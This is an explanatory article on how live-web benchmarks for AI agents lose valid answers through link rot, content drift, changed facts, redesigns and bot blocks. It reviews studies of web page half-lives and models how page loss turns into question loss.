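# How Fast Web-Based Evaluations of AI Agents Lose Their Correct Answers

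## What a web-based agent evaluation measures and how its answers expire

A web-based agent evaluation tests how well an AI agent can find information or complete tasks on the web. An *agent* is an AI model that acts in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a browser. It picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. Researchers use these evaluations to compare agents and track their progress, usually with a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

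Some benchmarks confine the agent to a *fixed collection* (a closed set of stored pages) or a *sandbox* (a closed environment, such as a self-hosted website, whose state the tester controls and can reset). In a *live-web evaluation*, the agent uses the public web as it is on the day of the run. This is closer to how people use agents, but the tester doesn't control a large part of the test. Pages disappear, their contents change and facts change, while the tasks and stored answers stay the same. A task that has expired in this way can make a capable agent appear to fail. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) rechecked an older benchmark in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that many of its tasks had expired.

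### From task to score

The tester gives the agent a task in ordinary words, and the agent works until it stops on its own or runs out of steps. The result may be a sentence, a number or a change to a website. A scoring rule compares it with what the benchmark's makers stored as correct, which for a question is called the *reference answer* or ground truth. The score is the share of tasks that pass.

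*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for such a score to be meaningful. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the scoring rule returns a pass if and only if the agent did the task. Both can hold when a benchmark is published and fail a year later without anyone changing it. A *valid task*, then, is one that an agent can still do and whose scoring rule still accepts the right result.

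Web-based tasks come in two main types. In the first, the agent uses the web to answer a question. An invented example is "How many lighthouses in the Norrey Islands can visitors climb?", with the reference answer 7. The agent can look anywhere, and only its final answer counts. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) presents 466 similar questions for AI assistants. Most require web browsing, and all have a single short answer. One asks how many people were enrolled in a particular clinical trial, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health; the answer is 90. The agent is prompted to end with a number, a few words or a list, which a program compares with the reference answer, allowing for small differences in format. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to verify, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep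 Research Agents* (2025).

The other type is a task carried out on a website. Suppose the islands have a ferry company and the task is: "On the company's website, put a return crossing for two adults and a car on 14 June 2026 into the basket." The result is a state of the site, and there may be several good ways to reach it. Some benchmarks check that state with a program that inspects the final web address or some element of the page. Others use a *judge model*, an AI model that decides whether an agent's result is correct.

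For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, each with the sequence of actions a person took to complete it. In their test, the agent predicts the next recorded action from *snapshots*, copies of the pages saved at a known time, without contacting the live sites. The dataset also includes the network traffic, which permits *replay*: repeating recorded actions, or serving recorded responses, instead of contacting the live site. Later benchmarks ran many of the same tasks on the live web, which exposed them to any changes to the sites since the tasks were collected.

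*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used live websites from the start. It has 643 tasks across 15 popular sites, and a judge model reads the agent's answer and its last screenshots. Many of the tasks fall between the two types, since they ask for a piece of information but expect the agent to get it from a particular site. The paper's opening example asks for the price of a two-year protection plan for a games console on Amazon, which was $30.99. He and colleagues did not expect that price to hold for long. They labelled a reference answer "golden" if they could list the acceptable responses and thought them stable in the short term, and "possible" if the task was open-ended, had too many right answers to list or depended on real-time information such as flight prices. Only about a fifth of the tasks got a golden answer.

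### Five ways to lose an answer

In the lighthouse example, suppose two years have passed since the question came out. On the day of its release, a page on the website of the islands' heritage trust stated that visitors could climb seven of the lighthouses.

**The page is gone.** The trust rebuilds its website, and the old address now leads to an error message. This is *link rot*, a term that *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) uses for web resources that vanish after a scholarly article has cited them. If no other page has the number, the agent cannot finish the task, and "I could not find this" scores the same as a wrong guess. But if a travel guide also gives the figure, a competent agent finds it there and the score does not change. The ferry task names the site, so the agent has less room to use another source.

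**The page has changed.** Now suppose the address still works, but the trust has rewritten the page for winter visitors, and it mentions only the five lighthouses that stay open in January. Visitors can still climb seven over the year, so the reference answer is still true. A careful agent may well report five, and the scoring rule would mark it wrong. Jones and colleagues call this *content drift*, which they define as the content at an address changing so much that it no longer represents what the author originally cited. (*Reference rot* is link rot and content drift together.) They point out that a dead link produces an error message, whereas a reader who meets drifted content cannot tell that it used to be different; the same is true of an agent.

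Pages vary widely in how much they drift. In examples from Jones and colleagues, the homepage of the IceCube neutrino observatory changed almost beyond recognition within about three months in 2009, while a table on a University of Hawaii astronomy page stayed identical for 19 years. A change affects a question only if it touches the passage the answer depends on, and most changes to most pages would not. If the trust swaps its photographs and updates the café's opening hours, the answer is as easy to find as before.

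**The fact has changed.** The trust restores an eighth lighthouse and opens it to visitors. An agent that finds this out correctly answers eight, but is marked wrong because the answer key is out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *When Benchmarks Age*. A question set released in 2023 still lists China as the most populous country in the world, though the right answer is now India. They studied language models answering factual questions rather than agents with browsers, but the scoring works the same way.

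This is arguably the worst of the five because, besides lowering scores, it rewards agents for not looking up the current answer. An agent that recalls "seven" from its training data without opening a browser passes, and so does one that relies on an out-of-date travel guide. A question that specifies a date avoids this problem. One GAIA question about astronauts specifies "as of August 2023", so later spaceflights cannot falsify the answer. However, the agent then has to find evidence about a past state of the world, and that evidence may have disappeared.

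A change of fact can overlap with content drift, since the trust will presumably update its page when the eighth lighthouse opens. But a change of fact makes the stored answer false, while drift alone leaves it true but no longer supported by the page.

**The site's layout or functions have changed.** The trust replaces its list with an interactive map, and the agent has to filter it for lighthouses that visitors can climb. The answer is still seven, and an agent that can use the map can still find it, but the question is now harder than when its makers wrote it.

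Tasks carried out on a website are more affected by this. If the ferry company drops online booking, nobody can finish the task. If it redesigns the basket page, the agent may do everything right and still fail, because the checking program looks for an element by its old name. Zhu and colleagues found this second problem in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, some of which involve live websites. Its checkers located parts of a page by labels in the page's code. The sites changed those labels and other details, so the benchmark understated what a leading agent could do.

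A task can also expire without any change to the site, because the date it names has passed, as with the ferry of 14 June 2026. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebVoyager has a number of such tasks, including a search for a hotel in Bali for the first days of January 2024.

**The site blocks automated visitors.** People can still read the correct number on the page, but the trust has installed a check that turns programs away, often a CAPTCHA, which is a puzzle meant to tell people from software. The agent cannot finish unless it finds the answer elsewhere. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe an agent that was looking for a place to eat, got an error from one search engine, switched to Google and got a CAPTCHA.

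When He and colleagues chose their 15 websites, they left out those that required a login or a CAPTCHA but included the Cambridge Dictionary. By October 2026, the test browser used in *Back to Basics* (2026) faced a bot check on nearly every visit to that site. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that such measures will become more restrictive. But blocking depends only partly on time. *Back to Basics* also reports that the checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased, so two laboratories testing the same agent in the same week could be blocked at different rates.

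Failing an agent that gives up at a bot check can be fair if the task allows other sources, because obstacles are part of the web and finding another source is a real skill. Akkil and colleagues call such obstacles realistic challenges. But if the task requires that particular site, the agent can continue only by defeating a check meant to keep programs out, and few benchmarks are designed to measure that.

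The final score does not distinguish any of these problems from a failure by the agent. Telling them apart requires reading the records of failed runs. Dong and colleagues did this, sorting the runs into genuine agent failures, correct results that the checker rejected, and broken tasks. Their broken tasks include both blocked sites, where the agent cannot finish, and stale reference answers, where it can finish correctly but is marked wrong. This is a reasonable way to sort failures by cause, but it means that a count of "broken" tasks from one audit may not match a count of "impossible" tasks from another.

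### What decay is not

Decay here means a loss of validity after publication because the web or the world has changed. Its speed can be measured by the *loss rate*, the share of still-working pages or tasks that fail per year, or by the *half-life*, the time it takes for half of a set to fail. Both measures need a starting point at which the tasks worked, so they are complicated by *original errors*, which were already present at publication.

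Suppose the makers of the lighthouse question had miscounted, and visitors could only ever climb six. Correct answers would then be marked wrong from the first day. Someone who audits the benchmark two years later would see that the stored answer disagrees with the trust's website and may well assume it went out of date. Without a record of the page at publication, it is hard to tell whether the answer was ever right. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of an agent on live websites, shows how easily outdated answers can be confused with ones that never matched the site. Its failure analysis has a single category for reference answers that no longer match because the data changed and for those that may have differed from the start because they rest on another definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100.

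Errors present from the start are common enough to matter. When Mialon and colleagues had two more people answer each new GAIA question, roughly a third of the questions had to be corrected or removed, before any had time to go out of date. Tasks can also be badly worded. WebVoyager has a task to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, but Akkil and colleagues note that the intent is often just to find one.

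The scoring rule can also contain errors. In one run that Dong and colleagues examined, an agent correctly picked out the book recommendations it had to find and still failed. That task came from WebArena, which runs on self-hosted websites, so changes to the live web cannot explain the failure. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) traces such faults to the way agent benchmarks depend on instructions, reference programs, checking code and the software environment all fitting together. Checking the stored answers alone will not expose a mismatch. Errors present from the start can also work in the agent's favor. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, some requests are deliberately impossible, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed them.

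*Leakage* is the other thing people confuse with decay. Somebody posts the lighthouse question online together with its answer, and from then on an agent can score without doing the work. The answer may reach the agent through its training data, or the agent may come across it while searching during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides leakage during search into three levels. At the mildest, the search results show the benchmark's name or question identifiers. Next, the agent finds the very passage from which the makers built the question, which narrows the search a great deal. At worst it finds the explicit answer, and the research task becomes a matter of looking it up. BrowseComp is increasingly exposed to this, according to *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), because its questions and answers turn up in papers, leaderboards and logs. (*Date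 leakage* is a narrower term, for information from after a snapshot's stated date reaching the agent.)

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to "decay" both through contaminated training data and through the disappearance of information from the web. Using one word for both problems makes sense when asking how long a benchmark stays useful, but not when estimating how fast correct answers expire, because leakage raises scores and the loss of valid tasks mostly lowers them. A benchmark on which agents score the same as last year may have lost some of its tasks and leaked others. Leakage can also hide an expired answer to a single question. After the eighth lighthouse opens, an agent that checks the trust's website answers eight and fails, while an agent that finds the leaked answer says seven and passes.

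## Measurements of how fast web pages disappear and change

Researchers have measured link rot and content drift since the 1990s. Most of them were concerned with footnotes rather than AI agents, but footnotes and benchmark questions both rely on a web page still containing the information someone once found there. Estimates of a web page's half-life range from about two years to about 15, and estimates of how many working pages have changed range from 6% to 76%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted.

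### Pages that have disappeared

The largest recent measurement comes from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that regularly copies pages from across the web. They took about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023, using the March/April crawl where there was one, so they knew each page had existed when it was crawled. In October and early November 2023 they checked which pages were still there. The second row gives the percentage that were gone.

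| Year of crawl | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone by autumn 2023 (%) | 38 | 35 | 31 | 30 | 26 | 31 | 32 | 27 | 22 | 15 | 8 |

Chapekis and colleagues report that 25% of all the pages they sampled had disappeared, slightly below the average of the yearly figures (about 27%). Of all sampled pages, 16% were missing from sites that still worked, and 9% were missing because the whole domain had gone.

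These numbers don't fit a constant loss rate. Of the pages from spring 2023, 8% disappeared in about half a year, which would imply a half-life of between four and five years. Of the pages from 2013, 38% disappeared in ten and a half years, which would imply a half-life of about 15 years. The most likely explanation is that pages differ in durability, so the loss rate falls as the fragile ones disappear. Pages from 2019 had also fared worse than pages from 2017, despite being younger. Each column of the table covers a different set of pages, so the cause may be that Common Crawl collected a different mix in different years.

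Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as inaccessible if its domain no longer appeared in the domain name system (the directory that turns site names into machine addresses) or if the server returned one of nine status codes. A status code is the three-digit number a server sends in response to a request, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". Four of the nine (204, 400, 404 and 410) mean that there is no page to send or that the server could not interpret the request. The other five (500 to 503, and 523) mean that the server failed to handle the request or could not be reached.

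They counted everything else as accessible, including most timeouts and *soft 404s*, pages that display a "not found" message even though the server returns a success code. Refusals such as 403 ("forbidden") aren't among the nine either, so they didn't count a site as lost if it blocked their program. They checked in several rounds, changing how their program identified itself and giving slow servers more time.

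Chapekis and colleagues describe this as the most conservative estimate possible, which is nearly right. A few of the nine codes can signal a temporary fault, so some of the pages counted as gone may have come back the next day. But the larger omissions all make the estimate understate the loss. The biggest is that the study counted any page that still loaded as accessible, even if its content had changed.

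They also checked links on pages that existed in spring 2023.

| Where the links were | Links checked | Dead links | Pages with at least one dead link |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government pages | 4.2 million | 6% | 21% |
| News sites (links to other sites only) | 7.1 million | 5% | 23% |
| References in English Wikipedia | about 1 million | 11% | 54% |

Among government pages, those of city governments had the most broken links. Popularity made almost no difference for news sites, where 25% of pages on the busiest fifth of sites had a dead link, compared with 26% on the least busy fifth. These figures are not loss rates, because the links were of all ages and editors had presumably repaired some of them. The Wikipedia row is the most relevant to benchmarks, since an editor chose each of those pages to support a particular statement. Although one reference in nine was dead, more than half of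 the articles had at least one dead reference, because an article depends on several pages at once.

Social media posts disappear much faster. Chapekis and colleagues collected 4.8 million public tweets in March and April 2023 and followed them until mid-June, when 18% were no longer visible. About 3% disappeared within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. For 60% of the missing tweets, the whole account had been deleted, suspended or made private. About 6% of all the tweets disappeared and later came back, so a post that is missing at a single check may only be temporarily hidden.

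### Why the half-lives differ

Older studies mostly found faster decay. McCown, Chan and colleagues (2005) summarise several of them in *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, which also measures links in an online journal about digital libraries. Starting in December 1996, Wallace Koehler followed a random set of web addresses. Diomidis Spinellis, and separately Steve Lawrence and colleagues, checked links in computer science papers. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) gives a new estimate based on repeated crawls of German university websites.

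| Study | What it followed | When it checked | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler | 361 random web addresses | the same set repeatedly, from 1996 | about 2 years |
| Spinellis | 4,224 links in articles from 1995–1999 | 2000 and 2002 | about 4 years |
| Lawrence and colleagues | 67,577 links in articles from 1993–1999 | once, in May 2000 | about 6 years |
| McCown and colleagues | 4,387 links in articles from 1995–2004 | 72 times over 25 weeks | about 10 years |
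| Paris and colleagues | addresses on German university sites | 15 crawls, 2013–2021 | about 2.2 years |
| Chapekis and colleagues | pages crawled in 2013 | autumn 2023 | about 15 years, at a constant rate |

Much of the difference between the studies must come from something other than the web becoming more durable, because the German study covers almost the same decade as the Pew study and gives a half-life close to Koehler's. Greater durability may explain part of it, since McCown and colleagues suggest that site administrators had learned to keep addresses stable.

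Part of the difference comes from how the pages were chosen. Koehler's addresses were random, whereas authors choose the pages they cite and tend to choose dependable ones. McCown and colleagues think D-Lib Magazine authors may have chosen with special care because preservation is their profession. Within that journal, about 30% of all links were dead, but the share was about 52% for personal homepages and 83% for addresses with a non-standard port number, which is often a sign of an improvised server. Michael Nelson and Danette Allen studied 1,000 items held in digital libraries and found only 3% missing after about a year, once they had searched by hand for the ones that had moved.

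Professionally maintained sites can also disappear. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2025) found that more than a fifth of Europe's repositories, where universities keep their research online, were dead. So were more than 40% of the interfaces that let programs read them. Some of these repositories, which Macgregor and Davidson call zombies, had come back at a new address while the old links stayed broken.

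The German estimate is low partly because it measures something slightly different. Each crawl started from about 150 university sites and stopped after roughly 100 million records, so it caught only some of the addresses it could have reached. An address missing from a later crawl may have vanished, or the crawler may just not have got to it. Paris and colleagues separate the two with a simple model. If each crawl is a random draw containing a share *c* of all reachable addresses, and a share *α* of addresses survives each year, then two crawls *t* years apart should overlap by

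overlap = *c* × *α*^*t*

Fitting this to every pair of crawls gave *c* = 0.46 and *α* = 0.73, so about 27% of addresses turned over each year. The fit explains 95% of the variation. But a crawler finds pages by following links, so a working page counts as gone once nothing links to it. University sites also automatically generate many addresses that few people would cite, such as those for calendars and search results. The 27% is therefore probably too high for a page that a benchmark maker has chosen by hand.

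The studies also differ in what they count as a dead link. McCown and colleagues counted refusals and empty pages as dead, and neither they nor Chapekis and colleagues tried to detect soft 404s. Lawrence and colleagues extracted anything that looked like an address, including made-up examples that had never worked. Of 300 invalid links they examined, 32% were examples or contained typing errors. Temporary failures can also inflate the count. On one day in October 2004, the number of dead links in the D-Lib study jumped because servers at the US National Science Foundation were returning errors, and it fell back afterwards. A study that checked links only on that day would have counted those pages as lost.

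The studies also measure time differently. Koehler followed the same addresses for about 20 years, after which only two still worked. Most of the citation studies instead compared articles of different ages at one moment and estimated the half-life from the trend. In D-Lib Magazine, 6% of links from 2004 and 52% of links from 1995 were dead in early 2005, so the ten-year half-life is about the age of the oldest links. The starting point also differs, because an author may visit a page a year or more before the article appears. A page lost in between counts as already dead on the day of publication.

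That delay explains much of the disagreement among the citation studies. McCown and colleagues estimate that 23% of the links in the Lawrence data were dead at the start and that about 5% a year were lost after that. In their own data, 6% were dead at the start and the yearly loss was also about 5%. Spinellis's links started at 20% dead and lost about 10% a year for the next three years. A later study of doctoral dissertations fits the same pattern. Massicotte and Botter (2017), in *Reference Rot in the Repository*, tested 11,437 links in dissertations from Concordia University in Montreal, mostly around the turn of 2016. Overall 23% were dead, ranging from 15% for dissertations from 2015 to 31% for those from 2011. Dissertations take years to write, so a high starting level is expected, and the share of dead links then rose by about four percentage points a year.

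Benchmark makers usually check their pages shortly before release, so few pages should be missing at the start, and the yearly loss rate is the more relevant figure for benchmarks. For pages that people have deliberately selected, about 5% a year is a reasonable central estimate for link rot alone. The rate could easily be twice that for a benchmark that relies on personal pages or the sites of small organisations.

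### Detecting pages that have changed

A researcher can find a dead link with one request, but detecting that a page has changed requires a record of its earlier content, and a web archive is usually the only place to look for one.

Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, checked for such records of just over a million web links in scientific articles from 1997 to 2012, excluding links to other journal articles. According to their subtitle, one in five articles suffers from reference rot. This figure counts articles, although Macgregor and Davidson repeat it as a fifth of links. Many articles have no web links and so can't be affected. Among articles with such links, the share rises to seven in ten.

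Neither figure measures content drift. Klein and colleagues called an article "infected" if at least one of its links was dead or had no archived copy from within two weeks of publication. An unchanged page would therefore still count against the article if no archive had saved it in that window. Of 7,836 arXiv preprints from 2004 with web links, 2,281 had a dead link, but 4,981 counted as infected. The study is good evidence that archives have gaps, but it can't be used to estimate how fast pages change.

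Jones and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, returned to the same links two years later to measure drift directly. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They searched 19 web archives for two copies of each page, the last one before the article came out and the first one after. If the text of the two copies was identical, they took it to be what the author had seen. About 30% of the links passed this test.
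2. In August 2015 they fetched the current version of each of those pages. For 21% there was nothing to fetch.
3. They compared the text of the old and current versions for the 241,091 links where that was possible.

The page had changed in 76% of those comparisons. Even for articles from 2012, only about a quarter of the linked pages were still online and unchanged three years later.

However, Jones and colleagues counted a page as unchanged only if the two versions of its text scored 100 out of 100 on all four standard measures of similarity. A new name in a menu or a new year in the copyright notice could make a page count as changed. This strictness suits the first step, where the aim was to be sure of the original text, but in the third step it means that a great many trivial edits count as drift. On the other hand, the team kept only pages that had stayed the same around the time of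 publication. This favoured pages that rarely change, so the true share with any alteration at all may be above 76%.

Jones and colleagues also gave results for a looser standard, an average score above 80. By that standard, between 60% and 70% of the pages linked from 2012 articles were still available and similar enough in 2015. However, text can meet this standard even when its meaning has changed. In one of their short examples, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" get an average of 91.8, although the two sentences contradict each other. One reason is that two of the four measures compare only which characters the texts contain, and almost any two long English pages use the same letters.

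So a similarity score doesn't reliably show whether a particular fact on a page has changed. If the heritage trust rewrites the introduction to its lighthouse page, the score drops even though the answer is still there. If the trust only changes "seven" to "eight", the stored answer no longer matches the page, but the score hardly moves.

Human judgement gives a closer measure of drift. Massicotte and Botter visited 990 working links from 49 dissertations and compared the pages by eye with copies in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. For the 23% that had no copy, they relied on dates shown on the page and on how the dissertation described it. They found some drift in 492 of the links, about half, and sorted these by type.

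| What had happened to the page | Links |
|---|---|
| Minor redesign, still recognisable | 179 |
| Site that is continually updated, such as a news site or Wikipedia | 34 |
| Major change, but the material could be found | 42 |
| Material lost, for example because the domain had been sold | 54 |
| Custom "not found" page | 35 |
| Other, including missing images or sound and faulty archive copies | 148 |

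The cited material was clearly gone from the 54 lost pages and the 35 "not found" pages, which together make up 9% of the working links. Adding the major changes and the whole miscellaneous group would bring this to 28%, but some cases in that group were problems with the archive rather than the live page. The share of working links that no longer led to the cited material was therefore between a fifth and about half of the share that had changed.

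The lifetime of individual page elements is the relevant measure for tasks carried out on a website, because even a minor redesign can break the checking program. Jones and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Eytan Adar and others that followed such elements and found a median survival rate of 95% after a week, 63% after five weeks and 11% after a year. Elements disappeared far faster than whole pages did in any of the half-life estimates. The figures are old, and modern sites are built differently, but they give some idea of why a checker tied to page structure stops working before the page itself disappears.

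### Losses that look like success

Most of these studies first sort pages by HTTP status code, but a page that returns 200, the code for success, may no longer exist. A site may redirect visitors from a deleted page to its homepage, or show them an error message, and return 200 in both cases.

Legal citations offer a good test because a legal footnote usually states exactly what the source is supposed to show. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, collected all 555 links in US Supreme Court opinions from 1996 onwards. In June 2013, 353 of them returned status code 200. Research assistants opened each of those pages and found the cited material in 277 cases. Half of all the links had therefore failed, compared with 36% when judged by status codes alone.

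Of the other 76 links, 32 redirected to some other page, 29 led to custom "not found" pages and 3 led to blank pages. Only 5 led to real pages whose owners had updated them so that the cited material was no longer there. The remaining 7 were assorted cases. Jones and colleagues compare their own 76% with "around 50%" from this study, but the 50% includes dead links. The comparable figure is about 22%, the share of seemingly working links that no longer led to the right material, and most of that was link rot that looked like a working link.

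The assistants had no archived copies to compare with, so they will have missed some changes. Zittrain and colleagues give the example of a Corporation for Public Broadcasting page, cited in a 2009 case, that shows the corporation's current number of stations. The corporation updates the number without giving a date, so a reader who finds a different figure can't tell whether the page has changed or the court made a mistake. Someone auditing a benchmark likewise can't tell whether an answer that differs from the live page is out of date or was wrong from the start.

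For links up to 16 years old in three Harvard law journals, Zittrain and colleagues report a higher loss, more than 70%. This figure seems too high, because they chose their sample to include enough pages with each type of error code, which over-represented broken links. In their tables, 60% to 67% of all the links returned a 200, and 64% to 68% of the 200s they checked were good. Multiplying these two rates for each journal implies a loss of roughly 55% to 62%.

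Material may still be online even if its old link redirects elsewhere. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved its documents to a new site, links to individual documents led to the new homepage. Anyone following a footnote had to search for the document again, which web agents are supposed to be able to do. Rates of link rot therefore overstate the loss of answers wherever the same information exists at another address.

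*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), the most recent study of the problem, was written with AI agents in mind. It examines claims and the web pages cited for them, where a passage from 2023 is recorded as supporting the claim. If every HTTP 200 response is counted as the page, 21.9% of the pages that had supported their claims appear to have drifted silently. Excluding unusable responses lowers the figure to 5.8%. Of the 274 pages that had seemed to have drifted, 217 had not returned usable content: 96 were error pages, substitutes or parked domains; 73 were blocks or challenges aimed at automated visitors; and 48 were empty shells or partial pages.

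The same mistake leads to underestimates of link rot. Judged by status codes alone, 11.8% of the cited addresses were dead. Including soft 404s, which are error pages that return a success code, raised this to 16.0%. If soft 404s are about as common elsewhere, the Pew figures would need to go up by around a third.

The 5.8% is the most relevant available figure for a benchmark question because it concerns whether a readable page still supports a specific statement. It comes from only 57 cases and covers about three years, so it is limited evidence. Like the Supreme Court links, it suggests that people rarely rewrite a page in a way that removes one particular fact, and that pages far more often go missing or become unreadable to a program. Some of that unreadability depends on the program, so two agents can face different amounts of decay on the same questions on the same day. *When 200 OK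 Is Not an Answer* used a simple fetch that doesn't run a page's scripts. An agent with a full browser would probably see the content of many of the 48 shells and partial pages, and perhaps get past some of the 73 blocks.

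## Calculating benchmark loss from page loss

If about 5% of pages disappear each year, a benchmark may lose more or less than 5% of its questions. A question that depends on several pages is more likely to be lost than any one of them, while a question whose answer appears on several pages is less likely to be lost. Two short calculations show how large these effects are and how the loss changes agents' scores.

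### From pages to questions

Suppose every page has the same constant loss rate *r*, so each year removes the same fraction of the pages that are left. The share still working after *t* years is

*S* = exp(−*rt*)

and half of the pages have gone when *t* = ln 2 / *r*, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The Pew figure of 38% gone in ten years means that exp(−10*r*) = 0.62, so *r* is about 0.048 and the half-life is about 14.5 years. (Counting the extra half-year between crawl and check makes it about 15.) This rate is close to the 5% a year that seems reasonable for pages people have deliberately selected, so it will do as a starting value for a benchmark.

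A constant rate also means that a ten-year-old page is as likely to disappear next year as a new one. *DecLiNe* (2014) reports roughly this pattern for links between Wikipedia articles, which editors deleted with a half-life of about 23 months. Pages on the wider web don't follow the pattern as closely, but assuming a constant rate keeps the first steps simple.

Some questions need three facts, as in this invented example: "In what year did the engineer who designed the tallest lighthouse in the Norrey Islands begin his apprenticeship?" The agent has to find out which lighthouse is the tallest, who designed it and when he began his apprenticeship. If only one page states each fact, all three pages must survive, and the chance of that is *S*³. After two years *S* is 0.91, so the question has a 75% chance of still being answerable. Its half-life is a third of a page's, or 4.8 years.

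If *m* pages state each fact, counting the original, the fact becomes unavailable only when all *m* have gone. The chance of that is (1 − *S*)^*m* if the pages fail independently. A question that needs *k* facts therefore stays answerable with probability

[1 − (1 − *S*)^*m*]^*k*

For three facts and *r* = 0.048, this gives the following percentages of questions that an agent can still answer.

| Time since publication | One page per fact | Two pages per fact | Three pages per fact |
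|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 75 | 98 | 99.8 |
| 5 years | 49 | 87 | 97 |
| 10 years | 24 | 63 | 84 |

Substitute pages matter more than the rate of link rot. If each fact has only one page, halving the rate would raise the share of questions that survive two years from 75% to 87%, but adding one substitute page per fact would raise it to 98%. Over short periods, 1 − *S* is roughly *rt*, so the share of lost questions is roughly *k*(*rt*)^*m*. Halving *r* halves the loss when *m* = 1, whereas adding a page multiplies the loss by *rt*, which is about a tenth after two years.

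Some evidence suggests that substitutes are common. Steve Lawrence and colleagues found that between 23% and 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers were invalid, depending on the paper's year. According to *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009), a partly manual search then reduced the unreachable share to 3%. But the searchers had a citation and knew which document they wanted, while an agent starts with only a question. Benchmark makers also look for facts that are hard to find, which probably have fewer substitutes than average. For example, *m* may well be 1 for the enrolment figure of one clinical trial.

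The formula so far covers only whether the evidence is still available. The stored answer also has to be true, so the share of valid questions is the formula's result times *F*, the chance that the fact hasn't changed. If *F* is 90% after two years, the share falls from 75% to 68% with single pages, and from 99.8% to 90% with three pages per fact. Once each fact has enough substitute pages, almost all the remaining loss comes from changed facts, which adding pages can't prevent.

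### Pages that fail together

The formula assumes that pages fail independently, which they often don't. In the Pew sample, more than a third of the missing pages had disappeared along with their whole domain. Pages on the same server can also fail together. McCown and colleagues found that a single machine at Cornell University accounted for 37% of the dead links at one level of address depth.

Suppose the Pew proportion holds over two years, and that each of the three facts has all three of its pages on one site, with a different site for each fact. Only about 90% of questions then survive, instead of 99.8%, because closing a site removes a page and its substitutes together. Questions without substitutes do slightly better when their three necessary pages share a site. About 80% survive instead of 75%, because the page failures overlap. A benchmark maker who wants durable questions should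 therefore count the separate sites that state a fact, because copies within one site add much less.

Dependence between questions doesn't change the expected number of survivors, but it makes the actual number harder to predict. WebVoyager, for example, has about 43 tasks per site, so a bot check on one site could break around 7% of the benchmark overnight, and then no more tasks might break for a year.

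Substitutes also delay the loss. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of a machine with a backup component. Even if both components have constant failure rates, the machine's failure rate starts at zero and rises, because at first both would have to fail. In the table above, questions with three pages per fact lose 0.2% in the first two years but about 13 percentage points between years five and ten. Their yearly loss rate climbs towards 3*r*, or about 14%. An audit after two years would find almost nothing wrong and would not reveal the later rise.

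### Why a single half-life misleads

The assumption of a constant rate fails because, as the Pew figures suggested, some pages are more durable than others. Vaupel and Yashin show what happens when a population contains two groups, both with constant loss rates. If *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the two rates and *π* is the first group's share of the survivors, the rate an observer measures is

*μ* = *πμ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*μ*₂

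The more fragile group dies out faster, so its share of the survivors shrinks and the measured rate falls towards the sturdier group's rate. In their example, 80% of the population has a rate of 0.06 and the rest has a rate of 0.01. The combined rate starts at 0.05 and approaches 0.01, although no individual's risk changes. They suggest that this may be why released prisoners become less likely to reoffend over time, since some had reformed from the start and the others soon drop out of the count.

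A mixture of this kind fits the Pew data much better than a single rate does. The last column below shows an invented mixture, chosen to fit the data, in which a quarter of pages have a loss rate of 0.5 a year and the rest 0.02.

| Approximate age of pages (years) | Gone, Pew (%) | Single rate of 0.048 (%) | Two groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 22 | 11 | 21 |
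| 3.5 | 27 | 15 | 26 |
| 6.5 | 26 | 27 | 33 |
| 10.5 | 38 | 39 | 39 |

The mixture's estimate for pages from 2017 is still off by seven points, and other mixtures would fit about as well, so the two groups shouldn't be taken literally. But they do show how misleading a half-life based on the initial loss rate can be. The combined loss rate starts at 14% a year, which would imply a half-life of five years if it continued. It falls to about 2% after ten years, so the mixture takes about 20 years to lose half its pages.

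More recent evidence also points to mixed lifetimes. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, tested the single-rate model on Common Crawl data from 2020 to 2025. They fitted it separately to the overlap between pairs of crawls and to the growth in the number of distinct domains found. The two fits should have agreed if one survival rate applied to everything, but they clearly diverged. Treating about 40% of domains as permanent and the rest as short-lived removed most of the disagreement. That 40% can't be read as the share of the web that lasts, because it partly reflects which sites Common Crawl chooses to revisit, and because domains outlive individual pages. For German university sites, where the analysis used page addresses instead of domains, the permanent share was only about 6%.

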